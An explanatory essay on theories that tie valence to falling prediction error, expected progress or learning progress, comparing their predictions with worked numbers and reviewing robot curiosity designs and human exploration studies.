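# Valence as Learning Progress, and What It Predicts about Drives in Trained Agents

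## What are valence, prediction error and learning progress?

Valence is the positive or negative character of an experience. A warm bath has positive valence and a headache has negative valence. Psychologists commonly place emotions along at least two dimensions, valence and arousal, where arousal is the degree of activation (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017, *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*). Fear, for example, has negative valence and high arousal.

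According to one family of theories of valence, the brain keeps predicting what its senses will register next, and an experience feels good when the errors in those predictions are shrinking, or shrinking faster than expected, and bad when they are growing. Artificial intelligence researchers have worked with a closely related idea since the early 1990s, building learning programs that receive a reward when their predictions improve, which leads the programs to explore without anyone setting them a task. Whether such a program has a working equivalent of the pleasure of finding things out, and might come to want more of it, depends a good deal on which of several similar-sounding quantities is meant.

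### Valence and functional valence

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) includes pains, moods, hunger, nausea, humour, boredom and mental effort among the states that have it, and sets out what an internal state would have to be like to underlie it. The state must have a sign, so that good differs from bad, and it must come in degrees. It must also be occurrent, meaning that it happens at a particular time. The pain of a stubbed toe starts sharply and fades, whereas the belief that stubbing a toe hurts can stay in memory for years without hurting. Pleasant states also typically push towards more of the same, and unpleasant ones towards less.

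Everything in that list except the feeling itself describes what valence does. Researchers who want to study machines without first solving the problem of consciousness therefore speak of functional valence, a signal that plays the role of valence whether or not the system feels anything. Many philosophers hold that a being matters morally if it can feel good or bad. On that view, this kind of moral standing requires functional valence, but the valenced states must also be conscious.

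Several things resemble functional valence without being it. A preference is not valence, because a person can want something badly, get it, and feel little pleasure, which Williams thinks plausible in some addictions. A judgement that gold is valuable is not valence either. Tracking pain also differs from feeling it, since an actor can follow a character's pain closely while feeling fine. These distinctions matter for machines because a number in a computer program can easily have a sign, a size and a time at which it occurs, so finding such a number is weak evidence of functional valence. It is much harder to show that the number makes the system seek or avoid things the way pleasure and pain do in an animal.

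### Predictive models and their errors

A predictive model is whatever a system uses to anticipate its inputs. Neuroscientists who see the brain as a prediction machine say it has a generative model, which *Surfing uncertainty with screams*, a paper on the appeal of horror films, describes as a model of the statistical regularities behind changes in the world. Prediction error is the difference between what the system predicted and what it then observed. Someone who lifts an empty milk carton, thinking it is full, has a large prediction error. In a robot, the error is a number. If the robot predicts a distance of 20 centimetres and measures 17, its error is 3, or 9 if the program squares its errors.

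A system can reduce prediction error by changing its predictions or by changing its inputs. The person with the milk carton can stop expecting it to be full, or can fetch a full one. *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013) describes both routes in terms of free energy, a computable upper bound on how surprising an observation is under the system's model. Under the simplifying assumption that the probabilities are Gaussian (bell-shaped), minimising free energy amounts to minimising prediction error, and for most purposes a reader can treat the two as the same.

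*Mastering uncertainty* (Deterding, Andersen and colleagues, 2022), a paper on why people enjoy video games they may lose, defines uncertainty as expected prediction error. The less sure a system is of a prediction, the more error it should expect.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data can reduce. For example, a newcomer to a city is unsure when the buses run, but can mostly learn this by waiting at the stop for a week. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data is collected, as with the next toss of a fair coin.

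The line between them is less firm than the names suggest. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that what looks like noise to a simple model may have structure under a richer one that tracks more variables. For example, when a robot runs into a wall, the direction in which it bounces off is effectively random to the robot. Classical mechanics determines the direction, but to predict it the robot would need to know every physical property of its own body and of the wall.

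Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and hidden it, and a learner can take readings at two locations. Readings at the first are random coin flips unrelated to the hidden coin, while a reading at the second shows how the hidden coin landed. A learner that samples only the first location stays exactly one bit uncertain about what it would see at the second, however many readings it takes. A single reading at the second location removes all of that uncertainty. So "reducible" is short for "reducible by data this learner can get", and an agent that chooses where to look also chooses, to some extent, which of its uncertainties are reducible.

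### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent adjusts it to collect more reward over time.

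The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less. A stretch of corridor that brings little immediate reward can have a high value if it leads to the exit. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, stresses that an effective agent considers an action's value and not only its immediate reward.

The agent has to estimate values, and it learns from the mistakes in its estimates. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives the standard formula for such a mistake, the reward prediction error (also called the temporal difference error):

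$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, $V(s_t)$ is the estimated value of the state the agent was in, $V(s_{t+1})$ is the estimated value of the state it reached, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent moves from a junction it values at 10 to one it values at 12 and gets no reward. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 0 + 10.8 − 10 = 0.8. The step turned out slightly better than the agent had estimated, even though it brought no reward, so the agent raises its estimate for the first junction.

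A reward prediction error is different from the sensory prediction error in the milk carton example. Its sign shows whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, while a sensory prediction error measures only mismatch. An unexpected cheque and an unexpected bill may surprise a person equally, but the cheque produces a positive reward prediction error and the bill a negative one. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* calls the difference between the two settings fundamental. In studies that find a link between "prediction error" and mood, the term can refer to either kind.

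The reward can come from the task, such as points in a game, or from the agent's own learning, in which case it is called intrinsic. Moerland and colleagues distinguish the two by what the reward depends on. A reward for food depends on what the agent observes, so the agent never receives it in a world without food. A reward for curiosity depends on the agent's history and current model, so the agent can receive it anywhere. Since both rewards are numbers, a designer can add them, and the agent will trade one off against the other.

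"Curiosity reward" can mean an intrinsic reward for novelty, prediction error, information gain or learning progress, which is a model's improvement on the same kind of input. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016) propose in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* that learning progress is the reward that drives curiosity in people and animals. In their example, an infant soon loses interest in predicting what a wall will do, because it is too easy, and does not try to predict the colour of the next car to pass the window, which is new each time but unlearnable. The infant stays interested in how commands to the arm move the hand across the field of view, which is hard to predict at first but gets easier with practice.

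### How much error, and how fast it changes

The level of prediction error is its current size. Its rate of change is how fast it is rising or falling, and that rate can itself change. Joffily and Coricelli compare the rate to velocity and the change in the rate to acceleration. *How mood tunes prediction*, a paper on mood and depression, uses the term "error dynamics" for how error changes over time.

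Suppose four people are learning to throw darts, and each records their average miss in centimetres for three weeks. The first player's misses are 10, 10 and 10, so the error is large but its rate of change is zero. The second's are 10, 8 and 6, a steady fall of 2 a week. The third's are 10, 9 and 6, so the fall speeds up, and the fourth's are 10, 7 and 6, so it slows down, though both end at 6. A theory that ties valence to the level of error would predict that the first player feels worst. Joffily and Coricelli tie valence to the rate of change, so on their account constant error is neutral whether it is high or low.

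Other theorists compare the rate of improvement with an expected rate. *Tracking Emotions* (2020) presents this possibility alongside the simpler one. Suppose the player whose misses shrink by 2 centimetres a week had expected them to shrink by 3. The simple theory predicts a good feeling because the error is falling, while the comparative theory predicts a bad one because it is falling more slowly than expected. On the comparative theory, a player whose improvement slows need not feel bad if they expected it to level off.

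### Falling error is not the same as learning

The dart player's falling error is a sign of learning because the board stays the same. When the task changes, error can fall without learning.

An agent in a noisy room makes predictions with an average error of 8. When it walks into a quiet corridor, its error falls by 6, to 2. But if someone tests it on the room again, its error is still 8, so it has learned nothing. A second agent stays in the room and improves its predictions until its error on the same inputs drops from 8 to 5, so its learning progress is 3. A reward for falling error would be twice as large for the first agent as for the second.

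A little algebra separates the two effects. Write $E(m, x)$ for the average error of model $m$ on inputs from place $x$. An agent starts with model $m_0$ in place $x_0$ and ends with model $m_1$ in place $x_1$. The fall in its error is

$$E(m_0,x_0) - E(m_1,x_1) = \underbrace{[E(m_0,x_0) - E(m_1,x_0)]}_{\text{learning progress}} + \underbrace{[E(m_1,x_0) - E(m_1,x_1)]}_{\text{change of place}}$$

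The first bracket compares the old and new models on the same inputs. The second compares two places under the same model. The sum is 0 + 6 for the agent that walked out and 3 + 0 for the one that stayed. Two more agents show how much the quantities can differ. Both reduce their error from 8 to 5 in the room. One then goes into the quiet corridor, and the other goes into a workshop full of unfamiliar machines, where its error is 12.

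| What the agent does | Error at start and end | Fall in error | Error when tested again on the room | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks into the corridor | 8, then 2 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Stays and learns | 8, then 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Learns, then walks into the corridor | 8, then 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Learns, then enters the workshop | 8, then 12 | −4 | 5 | 3 |

The first and third agents start and finish with the same errors, but only one of them has learned anything. The fourth agent's error has gone up, but it has learned as much as the third. So to work out how much an agent has learned, an observer needs to know what the agent was looking at as well as how its error changed over time.

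Roboticists met this problem in practice. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) discusses earlier designs that rewarded a robot for any recent drop in its prediction error. These designs worked when the robot had only one kind of activity, such as turning its head to follow a light. But when a robot can switch between gripping objects and watching another robot, it earns a reward for moving from the high-error activity to the low-error one, and this reward can exceed the reward for real improvement at either. The paper proposes comparing errors only across situations of the same kind, and averaging them over recent attempts so that lucky predictions aren't mistaken for progress.

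The robot then has to work out for itself which situations are of the same kind. If it groups them badly, for example by treating the room and the corridor as one kind, "indoors", it will again count walking from one to the other as progress.

The agent in the corridor is also working properly, since changing one's inputs is one of the two legitimate ways to reduce prediction error. Leaving a loud party for a quiet hallway can be a relief. A theory that equates valence with falling error predicts that relief, while one that equates valence with learning progress would need some other explanation for it.

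### Two questions

The first question is whether valence is one of these quantities. The candidates are the rate of change of prediction error, that rate measured against an expected rate, and learning progress proper. There are also serious candidates from outside this family. *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (2024) defines valence as the utility of what happens minus the utility expected, which is close to reward prediction error. Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, ties valence to the body's own signals that it is moving towards or away from death.

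The second question is whether rewarding an agent for one of these quantities gives it anything like a drive. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner call their reward for learning progress a drive in the same sense as the drives to maintain food or heat, and by that standard any agent with the reward has the drive. In a more demanding sense, a drive is a lasting disposition to seek something, which competes with the agent's other aims and persists after the designer removes the reward.

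Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other. Human pleasure might track falling prediction error exactly, while agents trained on the same signal acquire no lasting drive to seek it. Or an agent could develop a persistent drive for learning progress during training even if human valence follows reward or the state of the body.

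## How could falling prediction error make an experience feel good?

In 1990 the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed that feelings reflect how fast a person is getting closer to their goals. People have goals at many levels, from being a good person to clearing snow off the path. Carver and Scheier thought that the mind tracks how quickly the gap between each goal and the current situation is closing, and compares that speed with the speed it expected. Suppose someone is paying off a debt at 500 euros a month. On this account, however much they still owe, they feel good if they expected to manage 300, bad if they expected 800, and neither if they expected 500.

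Van de Cruys (2017), in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, restates the proposal in terms of predictive processing, the view that everything the brain does serves to reduce prediction error. On this view, a goal is a prediction, so the gap between a goal and the current situation is one kind of prediction error. For example, a hungry person's brain predicts higher blood sugar than the body has, and a meal removes the error. A single account can therefore cover both the pleasure of a meal and the pleasure of getting a joke.

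Theorists who share this starting point still disagree about which property of the error makes an experience feel good.

### Valence as the fall in free energy

Joffily and Coricelli gave the idea an exact form, using free energy. The formula for free energy, in the notation of Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, is

$$F = D_{KL}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)] - \ln p(o)$$

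Here $o$ is what the system observes and $s$ is the hidden causes of the observation. The second term is the surprise. An observation to which the model gave probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with probability 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30. The first term measures how far the system's working guess about the causes, $q(s)$, is from the best guess its model allows. This term is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise. Free energy falls when observations fit the model better or when the working guess improves.

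Valence is then the speed of that fall:

$$\text{valence}(t) = -F'(t)$$

If free energy drops from 5 to 3 in one second, valence averages +2 over that second. If it climbs back to 5 over the next second, valence averages −2, and if it then stays at 5, valence is zero.

Joffily and Coricelli chose this definition to reconcile two older ideas, that living things must keep their free energy low and that people approach pleasure and avoid pain. They did not derive it from measurements of how people feel. They support it with the examples of magic and humour, where they say pleasure is greatest when a person goes from being surprised by the trick or joke to understanding it. Jokes fit this account well, but magic fits it less well because plenty of people enjoy tricks they never work out.

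People enjoy a surprise visit from an old friend, although the definition seems to imply that surprises are always unpleasant. Joffily and Coricelli reply that the brain's model has many levels, each with its own free energy and so its own valence. At a low level, the friend's appearance at the door violates the prediction that the friend is in a distant city, which is unpleasant. At a higher level, it fulfils an expectation of being close to loved ones, which is pleasant. The valences are reversed for a pedestrian who sees a cyclist about to hit them. The bicycle moves as the pedestrian predicts, which is pleasant at the level that deals with moving objects, but the approaching collision violates a higher-level expectation of being safe in the street.

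With enough levels, a theorist could explain almost any feeling after the event. To avoid this, the paper proposes that researchers first fix a particular model of the situation and then test what the theory implies under that model. That would make the theory testable, but the paper reports simulations and no such test on people.

### Hope, fear and the shape of the curve

Free energy can fall at a steady, increasing, or decreasing speed, and Joffily and Coricelli use these differences to define particular emotions. The first derivative, $F'$, gives the speed and direction of change, and the second derivative, $F''$, shows how the speed is changing.

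| What free energy is doing | $F'$ | $F''$ | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling faster and faster | negative | negative | Hope |
| Falling more and more slowly | negative | positive | Happiness |
| Rising faster and faster | positive | positive | Fear |
| Rising more and more slowly | positive | negative | Unhappiness |
| Turning from a rise to a fall | just below zero | negative | Relief |
| Turning from a fall to a rise | just above zero | positive | Disappointment |
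| Staying the same | zero | zero | Neutral |

The table implies that a person must pass through relief to get from fear or unhappiness to hope or happiness, and through disappointment to get back. Hope and happiness can alternate freely, as can fear and unhappiness.

Philosophers have usually distinguished these emotions by how certain a person is. In the paper's example, a traveller called Lucia hopes her train will be on time while she is unsure, and is happy about it once she knows. The table doesn't use certainty, so someone whose free energy is falling faster and faster counts as hopeful whether or not they have any thought about the future. Joffily and Coricelli present the labels as tentative and say it is still unclear what the second derivative corresponds to in psychology.

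When most people practise a skill, their error falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Oddly, the table classes such a learner as happy from the first lesson until the improvement stops, and never as hopeful.

### What valence does in the model

In Joffily and Coricelli's model, valence controls how fast the agent learns. Rising free energy suggests that the world has changed and that old evidence is out of date, so the agent should give more weight to what it sees next. Falling free energy suggests that the agent's picture of the world is sound, so it can afford to change its mind slowly. The rule is

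$$\ln \hat\sigma = \ln \sigma + \lambda F' - \tau$$

Here $\sigma$ is the agent's uncertainty about its current estimate, expressed as a variance, and $\hat\sigma$ is that uncertainty after valence has adjusted it. The number $\lambda$ sets how sensitive the agent is to valence. The paper interprets the constant $\tau$ as mood, and a negative $\tau$ keeps the agent permanently a little less certain of its estimate.

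The paper's main simulation uses $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\tau = -0.13$. With those values, a rise of 0.5 in free energy multiplies the agent's uncertainty by 1.70, and a fall of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.76. Suppose the agent estimates a 50% chance that a slot machine will pay out, with a variance of 1 on the model's internal scale, and the machine then pays. The agent raises its estimate to 64% if free energy has just risen by 0.5, but only to 58% if free energy has just fallen by 0.5.

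Joffily and Coricelli tested the rule on a sequence of 320 outcomes from a simulated slot machine that pays either one dollar or nothing. For the first 100 plays, the chance of a payout was 50%. For the next 120, the chance switched between 90% and 10% every 20 plays. The final 100 outcomes repeated the first 100 exactly. Joffily and Coricelli compared their agent with an existing model that has no valence and instead directly estimates how changeable the machine is.

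With sensitivity and mood both at zero, the agent averaged over everything it had seen. Its estimate settled at 50%, the true average over the whole sequence, and it missed the switches. With mood at −0.13 and sensitivity still at zero, it followed the switches about as well as the comparison model. It also settled down again in the final stretch, where the comparison model was less stable than it had been the first time through. Raising sensitivity to 0.8 made the agent quicker, brought its estimates closer to the true odds and made its uncertainty differ clearly between the calm and changeable periods. The agent used two hidden states and two parameters, while the comparison model used three of each.

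Mood therefore had a considerable effect before valence had any influence. If mood were set far below −0.13, the agent would become so unsure of everything that it could hardly distinguish calm periods from changeable ones.

Joffily and Coricelli used the same set-up to check the table of emotions. In 100 fresh runs, with sensitivity at 0.4, they measured the agent's uncertainty just after each emotion began. In calm periods it averaged 0.68 after hope or fear and 0.58 after happiness or unhappiness. In changeable periods the averages were 1.07 and 0.69. So hope and fear came with more uncertainty in the model, as the philosophers' definitions require, although uncertainty isn't part of the table. The check compares the model with those definitions and uses no data on people's actual hopes or fears.

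### Why valence is not a reward in this model

The slot-machine agent makes no choices, so it can't act to get more positive valence. It watches 320 outcomes and updates its estimate, and valence adjusts the size of the updates. It also has no preference for winning money. During a stretch with a 10% chance of winning, once the agent has adjusted its estimate, a play that pays nothing fits its predictions and can lower its free energy. A predictable losing streak can therefore have positive valence.

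If an agent of this kind could act, it would choose actions that keep free energy low, and once free energy was low, it could stay where it was. An agent that aimed to make free energy fall as often or as fast as possible would have to keep finding new errors to reduce. Van de Cruys makes a similar point about people. In his account, the emotional system does not aim to produce positive feelings as often as possible, and may instead shift the balance of good and bad feelings so that both remain available.

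A curiosity reward therefore goes beyond the theory of valence by training an agent to pursue a quantity that Joffily and Coricelli use to adjust learning. Evidence that this quantity matches human pleasure would not show that people pursue it, let alone that a machine would.

### Progress faster than expected

Van de Cruys defines valence as the speed at which prediction error falls, which is nearly the same as Joffily and Coricelli's definition, with prediction error in place of free energy. On this account, the same plate of food is delightful to a hungry person and dull to a full one because the hungry person has a larger error to remove. He also insists that valence is the changes in error themselves, not a separate feeling that they cause and the brain then has to evaluate.

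The difficulty is that people reduce prediction errors all the time without feeling much. Someone walking down a street corrects hundreds of small errors about where the ground is and how their weight is shifting, and walking is rarely a thrill. Van de Cruys deals with this by adopting Carver and Scheier's comparison. The brain learns how fast errors usually fall in a given situation, and what moves a person is a departure from that. With $E$ for prediction error and $r$ for the expected rate of reduction, the quantity becomes

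$$\text{valence} = -E' - r$$

He keeps part of the simpler version. A steady fall in error may produce a diffuse background sense of well-being, while unexpected changes in the rate produce the short, intense episodes that people ordinarily call emotions. Laughter is his best example. The set-up of a joke suddenly raises error, which leads the listener to expect little progress. The punchline then removes the error far faster than expected.

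Van de Cruys argues that the brain compares errors only within the same kind of input, a restriction that Joffily and Coricelli do not make. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner proposed a similar one for their robots.

The expected rate also explains why pleasures wear off. A baby loves peek-a-boo until it can fully predict that the face will come back. An adult who keeps making good progress comes to expect it, and the same progress then brings less pleasure. People may also differ in the rates they expect. Someone who always expects fast progress will often feel disappointed, even if they learn faster than anyone around them.

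Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017), in *The feeling of grip*, compare the slope of error over time with the slope a person expects. Error that falls faster than expected feels good, as when someone learning a language finds that they can chat easily with a stranger. Error that falls more slowly than expected feels bad. A person with a broken leg can still cross the room on crutches, but finds it frustrating to move much more slowly than usual. A large error need not feel bad if it comes during a general improvement.

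In Kiverstein and colleagues' account, valence also guides what a person does next. When error falls faster than expected, people should trust their current plan more, and when it falls more slowly, they should trust it less and consider something else. Their example is a weak swimmer who joins a class that turns out to be too advanced. The teacher has no time to help, and the swimmer feels an urge to leave and find a beginners' class. They treat the bad feeling and the urge to leave as the same state. Earlier authors had placed valence in the emotional experience alone, but Kiverstein and colleagues also place it in the possibilities for action that a person sees around them. For example, an apple looks inviting until the first bite shows that it is rotten, and then it looks repellent.

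Their other example is a concert-goer stuck in the middle of a row during a boring symphony. The music may be too simple to offer anything new or too complex to follow, and either way the listener makes no progress. A listener who expects no progress and makes none has a relative rate of zero and should feel neutral, so a miserable listener must have arrived expecting progress. Van de Cruys accepts something like this when he says that no unchanging situation will satisfy an agent that expects its errors to keep falling.

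Later work mostly keeps the comparison and tries to explain where the expected rate comes from. *Losing Ourselves*, a paper on meditation and on feelings of detachment from oneself, ties the expected rate to the plan a person has chosen, so the rate differs between plans. In *How mood tunes prediction*, mood is a running summary of how well a person has been doing across all their activities, and it shapes how well they expect to do next. In Joffily and Coricelli's simulation, by contrast, mood is a fixed number, unaffected by success or failure.

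Deterding and colleagues apply the idea to two kinds of video game whose appeal is hard to explain if players simply enjoy succeeding at challenges matched to their skill. Idle games have no apparent challenge, and even skilled players can expect long runs of failure in "Soulslike" games. They propose that both kinds regularly let players reduce uncertainty faster than expected. A player who has died twenty times at the same spot expects little progress, so even a small advance can exceed that expectation.

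### Expected progress, and confidence in one's actions

In predictive processing, a person consciously experiences the content of the brain's best current prediction. Prediction errors help to revise the predictions but are not predictions themselves, and neither is the speed at which they fall, so it is hard to see how anyone could feel that speed directly. Affective inference theory, which dates from 2020, addresses this problem by proposing that the brain also predicts how fast its errors will fall, and that valence is this expected rate of reduction.

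In affective inference theory, feeling good consists in a higher expected rate of progress. In the comparative theories of Van de Cruys and of Kiverstein and colleagues, the expected rate is the standard that actual progress has to beat, so a higher one makes any given progress feel worse. Suppose a lost hiker finds a good map and expects to become much less lost. According to affective inference theory, the hiker feels better at once, before taking a step. On the comparative theories, the map has also raised the standard, and the hiker will be disappointed if the path turns out to be slow.

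The theory also offers an explanation of what feelings are about. A person who meets a bear expects to do much worse at keeping prediction errors low, and the brain identifies the bear as the most likely cause of this change, so the person's fear is about the bear. In a mood such as general gloom, the brain has not settled on any one cause.

*Deeply Felt Affect* (Hesp, Smith and colleagues, 2021) focuses on actions rather than errors. It uses active inference, a mathematical framework in which an agent chooses between plans by predicting the free energy each would lead to. Better plans have lower expected free energy, which Whyte and colleagues break into three parts. Risk is how far the likely outcomes are from those the agent prefers. Ambiguity is how poorly the observations would reveal their causes. Novelty is how much the agent would learn about its own model, and it lowers the total.

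An agent may also be more or less confident in its way of choosing plans, and this confidence is called precision. Suppose two routes have expected free energies of 2 and 3. In a standard version of the calculation, an agent with a precision of 0.1 would choose the better route 52% of the time, and an agent with a precision of 4 would choose it 98% of the time. In *Deeply Felt Affect*, the agent infers its valence from the precision it expects its action model to have, which the paper calls subjective fitness. Feeling good thus amounts to confidence that one's way of acting suits the situation.

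The signal that raises or lowers this confidence is called "affective charge". *Born to act*, a later paper on desire and postponed action, explains it in terms of error reduction, with positive valence when the reduction speeds up and negative valence when it slows down. The paper also cites evidence that short bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, track changes in this kind of confidence. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like*, which builds on the same idea, reports that a computer simulation has tested the process, but that it remains unclear what brain mechanism could carry it out.

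In this branch of the theory, valence comes closer to being something an agent pursues. *Born to act* treats rising affective charge as something any feeling agent expects by default. Agents in active inference act to bring about what they expect, so an agent with that expectation would act to feel good. But its interest in learning still comes from a separate source, the novelty term in expected free energy, which would make the agent explore even if it had no valence.

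### One series of errors under each theory

Suppose a learner's prediction error, measured at equal intervals, is 10, 8, 6, 5, 4.5 and 4.5, and that the learner expects it to drop by 1.5 each time. The table compares three of the quantities. The last column compares each drop with the previous one to show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

| Step | Error | Plain rate of fall | Compared with the expected 1.5 | Compared with the previous drop |
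|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 8 | +2 | +0.5 | no previous drop |
| 2 | 8 to 6 | +2 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 to 5 | +1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 to 4.5 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 to 4.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The plain rate, which is Joffily and Coricelli's measure if error is used in place of free energy, never goes below zero. By this measure, the learner feels good for four steps and neutral at the fifth. The relative rate turns negative at the third step, while the learner is still improving. An experiment could therefore tell the theories apart at steps 3 and 4 by asking people how they feel when they are improving more slowly than they expected.

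The last column also turns negative at the third step, but it differs from the relative rate at the second step, where progress is fast but no faster than before. Kiverstein and colleagues sometimes describe error as falling faster than expected and sometimes describe its fall as accelerating. These are the same only for a learner who expects each drop to equal the last. The last column conflicts most sharply with Joffily and Coricelli's table of emotions, because they define happiness as a fall in error that is slowing down.

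Affective inference theory gives no single answer because the errors alone don't determine what the learner expects next. If the learner keeps expecting a drop of 1.5, valence stays at +1.5 throughout, even at the fifth step, when nothing improves. If the learner always expects the latest drop to repeat, valence is 2, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, the same as the plain rate. The errors alone don't determine valence for Hesp and colleagues either, since it depends on how the errors affect the learner's confidence in acting. The last column applies to their theory only through the explanation in *Born to act*.

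The plain rates column sums to 5.5, which is the first error minus the last. The total works out this way for any series, so it is zero whenever error rises and then returns to where it started. The relative rates column sums to −2, so by that measure the learner's experience was bad on balance, even though its error fell by more than half.

If the expectation were fixed, a learner who had mastered the task would score −1.5 at every step forever, so the theory is only plausible if the expectation adapts. If it moves halfway towards each new result, the relative rates are +0.5, +0.25, −0.88, −0.94 and −0.97. If the error then stays at 4.5, they shrink to −0.48 and −0.24 over the next two steps, so the bad feeling fades as the learner stops expecting progress.

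### Which of these theories require learning?

None of these accounts strictly measures learning. The first drop in the series, from 10 to 8, could come from a better model, a move to somewhere more predictable, a change in the surroundings or a lucky run. Joffily and Coricelli's measure counts all of these alike. Van de Cruys counts only drops within one kind of input, which excludes the gain from moving to an easier activity. But a meal would still count, because it removes the prediction error caused by hunger, even though the eater learns nothing.

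The comparative theories require some learning, because people need an expected rate of error reduction, and Van de Cruys suggests they acquire it largely from experience. But the fall in error itself doesn't have to come from learning. If someone expects to spend an hour working out a new phone, and a friend changes the settings back to the old ones, their errors fall much faster than expected. Affective inference theory requires even less, because a confident forecast of progress is enough to feel good, even if the forecast is wrong. For Hesp and colleagues, a person's confidence can return when they get back to a familiar road, even though they have learned nothing new about roads.

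Deterding and colleagues write that doing better than expected "can track learning progress". This holds when the task stays much the same, as in a game that a player repeats until they get it right. When the task changes, one can rise while the other falls. A trainee who moves from easy cases to hard ones may learn more in a week than in the month before while making more errors every day. If feeling follows the plain rate at which error falls, that week should feel bad. If it follows the relative rate, the week should feel even worse, unless the trainee expected the errors to rise. By a measure of learning progress, it would be the best week so far. AI researchers have tried to turn this measure into a reward, including Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built a theory of fun on it.

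## Do people seek learning progress, and do they enjoy it?

If learning progress is fun, people who can choose freely should pick activities they are improving at, and they should enjoy themselves more while they improve. Either prediction could hold without the other. A pianist may practise scales every day to improve without enjoying it, or may enjoy playing a piece they mastered years ago.

Both predictions are hard to test, because people who are improving at something are often also doing well at it. If a player enjoys a game more as their score rises, they may be enjoying the improvement or just the high score. To tell these apart, researchers need people who do well without improving, or who improve while still doing badly.

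### Choosing what to practise

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, gave people an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, players picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out at once whether they were right. In the easiest family, one feature determined the food, so monsters with a big flame might like fries and those with a small flame salad. The second family also varied in a feature that made no difference. In the third, the food depended on two features together. In the fourth, the program picked the food at random every time, so there was nothing to learn.

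After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 turns to use as they liked. They received a flat payment of one dollar. The researchers told 196 of the 382 players analyzed to learn as much as they could about all four families before a test, and gave the other 186 no goal. The players who expected a test used 37% of their turns on the unlearnable family, compared with 25% under an even split. Those without a goal used 23% of their turns there and 33% on the easiest family. Even so, 52 of the 186 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test.

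To find out what guided these choices, Ten and colleagues modelled each player as giving every family a score,

$$U = w_{PC}\,PC + w_{LP}\,LP$$

and tending to pick families with higher scores. Here $PC$ is the proportion of the player's last 15 guesses about that family that were correct, and $LP$ is how much that proportion changed between the earlier and later parts of those 15 guesses. The two weights show how much each quantity mattered to that player.

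The researchers compared models using the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower is better. A model that picks families at random scores 693. The model with separate terms for success and progress averaged 492, and scored about 22 points lower than each player's next-best model on average. It was the best model for 71% of the players who expected a test and 74% of the others. Because it separates progress from success, the result can't be explained by people preferring what they were good at. Every wrong guess in this game is a prediction error, so rising competence is the same as falling error here.

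The better fit shows that people's choices depended on progress, but not that people generally sought it, because adding progress to the model also improves the fit for players who tended to avoid it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the weight on progress averaged 0.06 in the group that expected a test and 0.08 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.63. Many players must therefore have had negative weights, meaning that they tended to avoid families on which their performance was changing.

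The measure of progress is also rather crude. It ignores the direction of change, so getting worse counts as much as getting better. Ten and colleagues chose this deliberately, following designs for artificial learners that return to a skill when they start to lose it. But the measure also counts changes due to luck. A player who guesses at random will show an average change of about 14 percentage points between the two parts of the window, while a player who always answers correctly will show none. The unlearnable family therefore scores higher on progress than a family the player has mastered.

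Some players did follow progress as the theory describes. Ten and colleagues picked out progress-seekers, who had a large positive weight on progress and little interest in their success rate, and compared them with error-seekers, who mainly sought out families they often got wrong. Both groups liked difficult families, but after about 80 turns the error-seekers drifted towards the unlearnable family and the progress-seekers did not. 64% of the progress-seekers mastered all three learnable families, against 35% of the error-seekers. Oudeyer and colleagues would expect this, since they proposed learning progress partly as a way to avoid wasting time on noise. But the cause could also run the other way, because a player who happens to work out the third family quickly will show a lot of progress on it while choosing it, and will therefore look like a progress-seeker.

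### Deciding when to leave and where to go

Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, looked separately at when people give up on an activity and what they pick next. They analysed data from 55 young adults who played hide-and-seek with three cartoon characters. A character went behind a long hedge, and the player clicked where they thought it would reappear before it came out. One character stayed around the same spot, with a lot of random scatter. Another had little scatter but often moved to a new spot, and the third was in between. Players could switch characters whenever they liked, and got no reward for a good guess.

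In this study, learning progress is the drop in error from one guess to the next. If a player misses by 12 centimetres and then by 5, their progress is 7, and if they then miss by 9, it is −4. When progress was one standard deviation higher, players were about 12% less likely to leave the character they were with (95% confidence interval 4% to 20%). The character's novelty had no clear effect on leaving.

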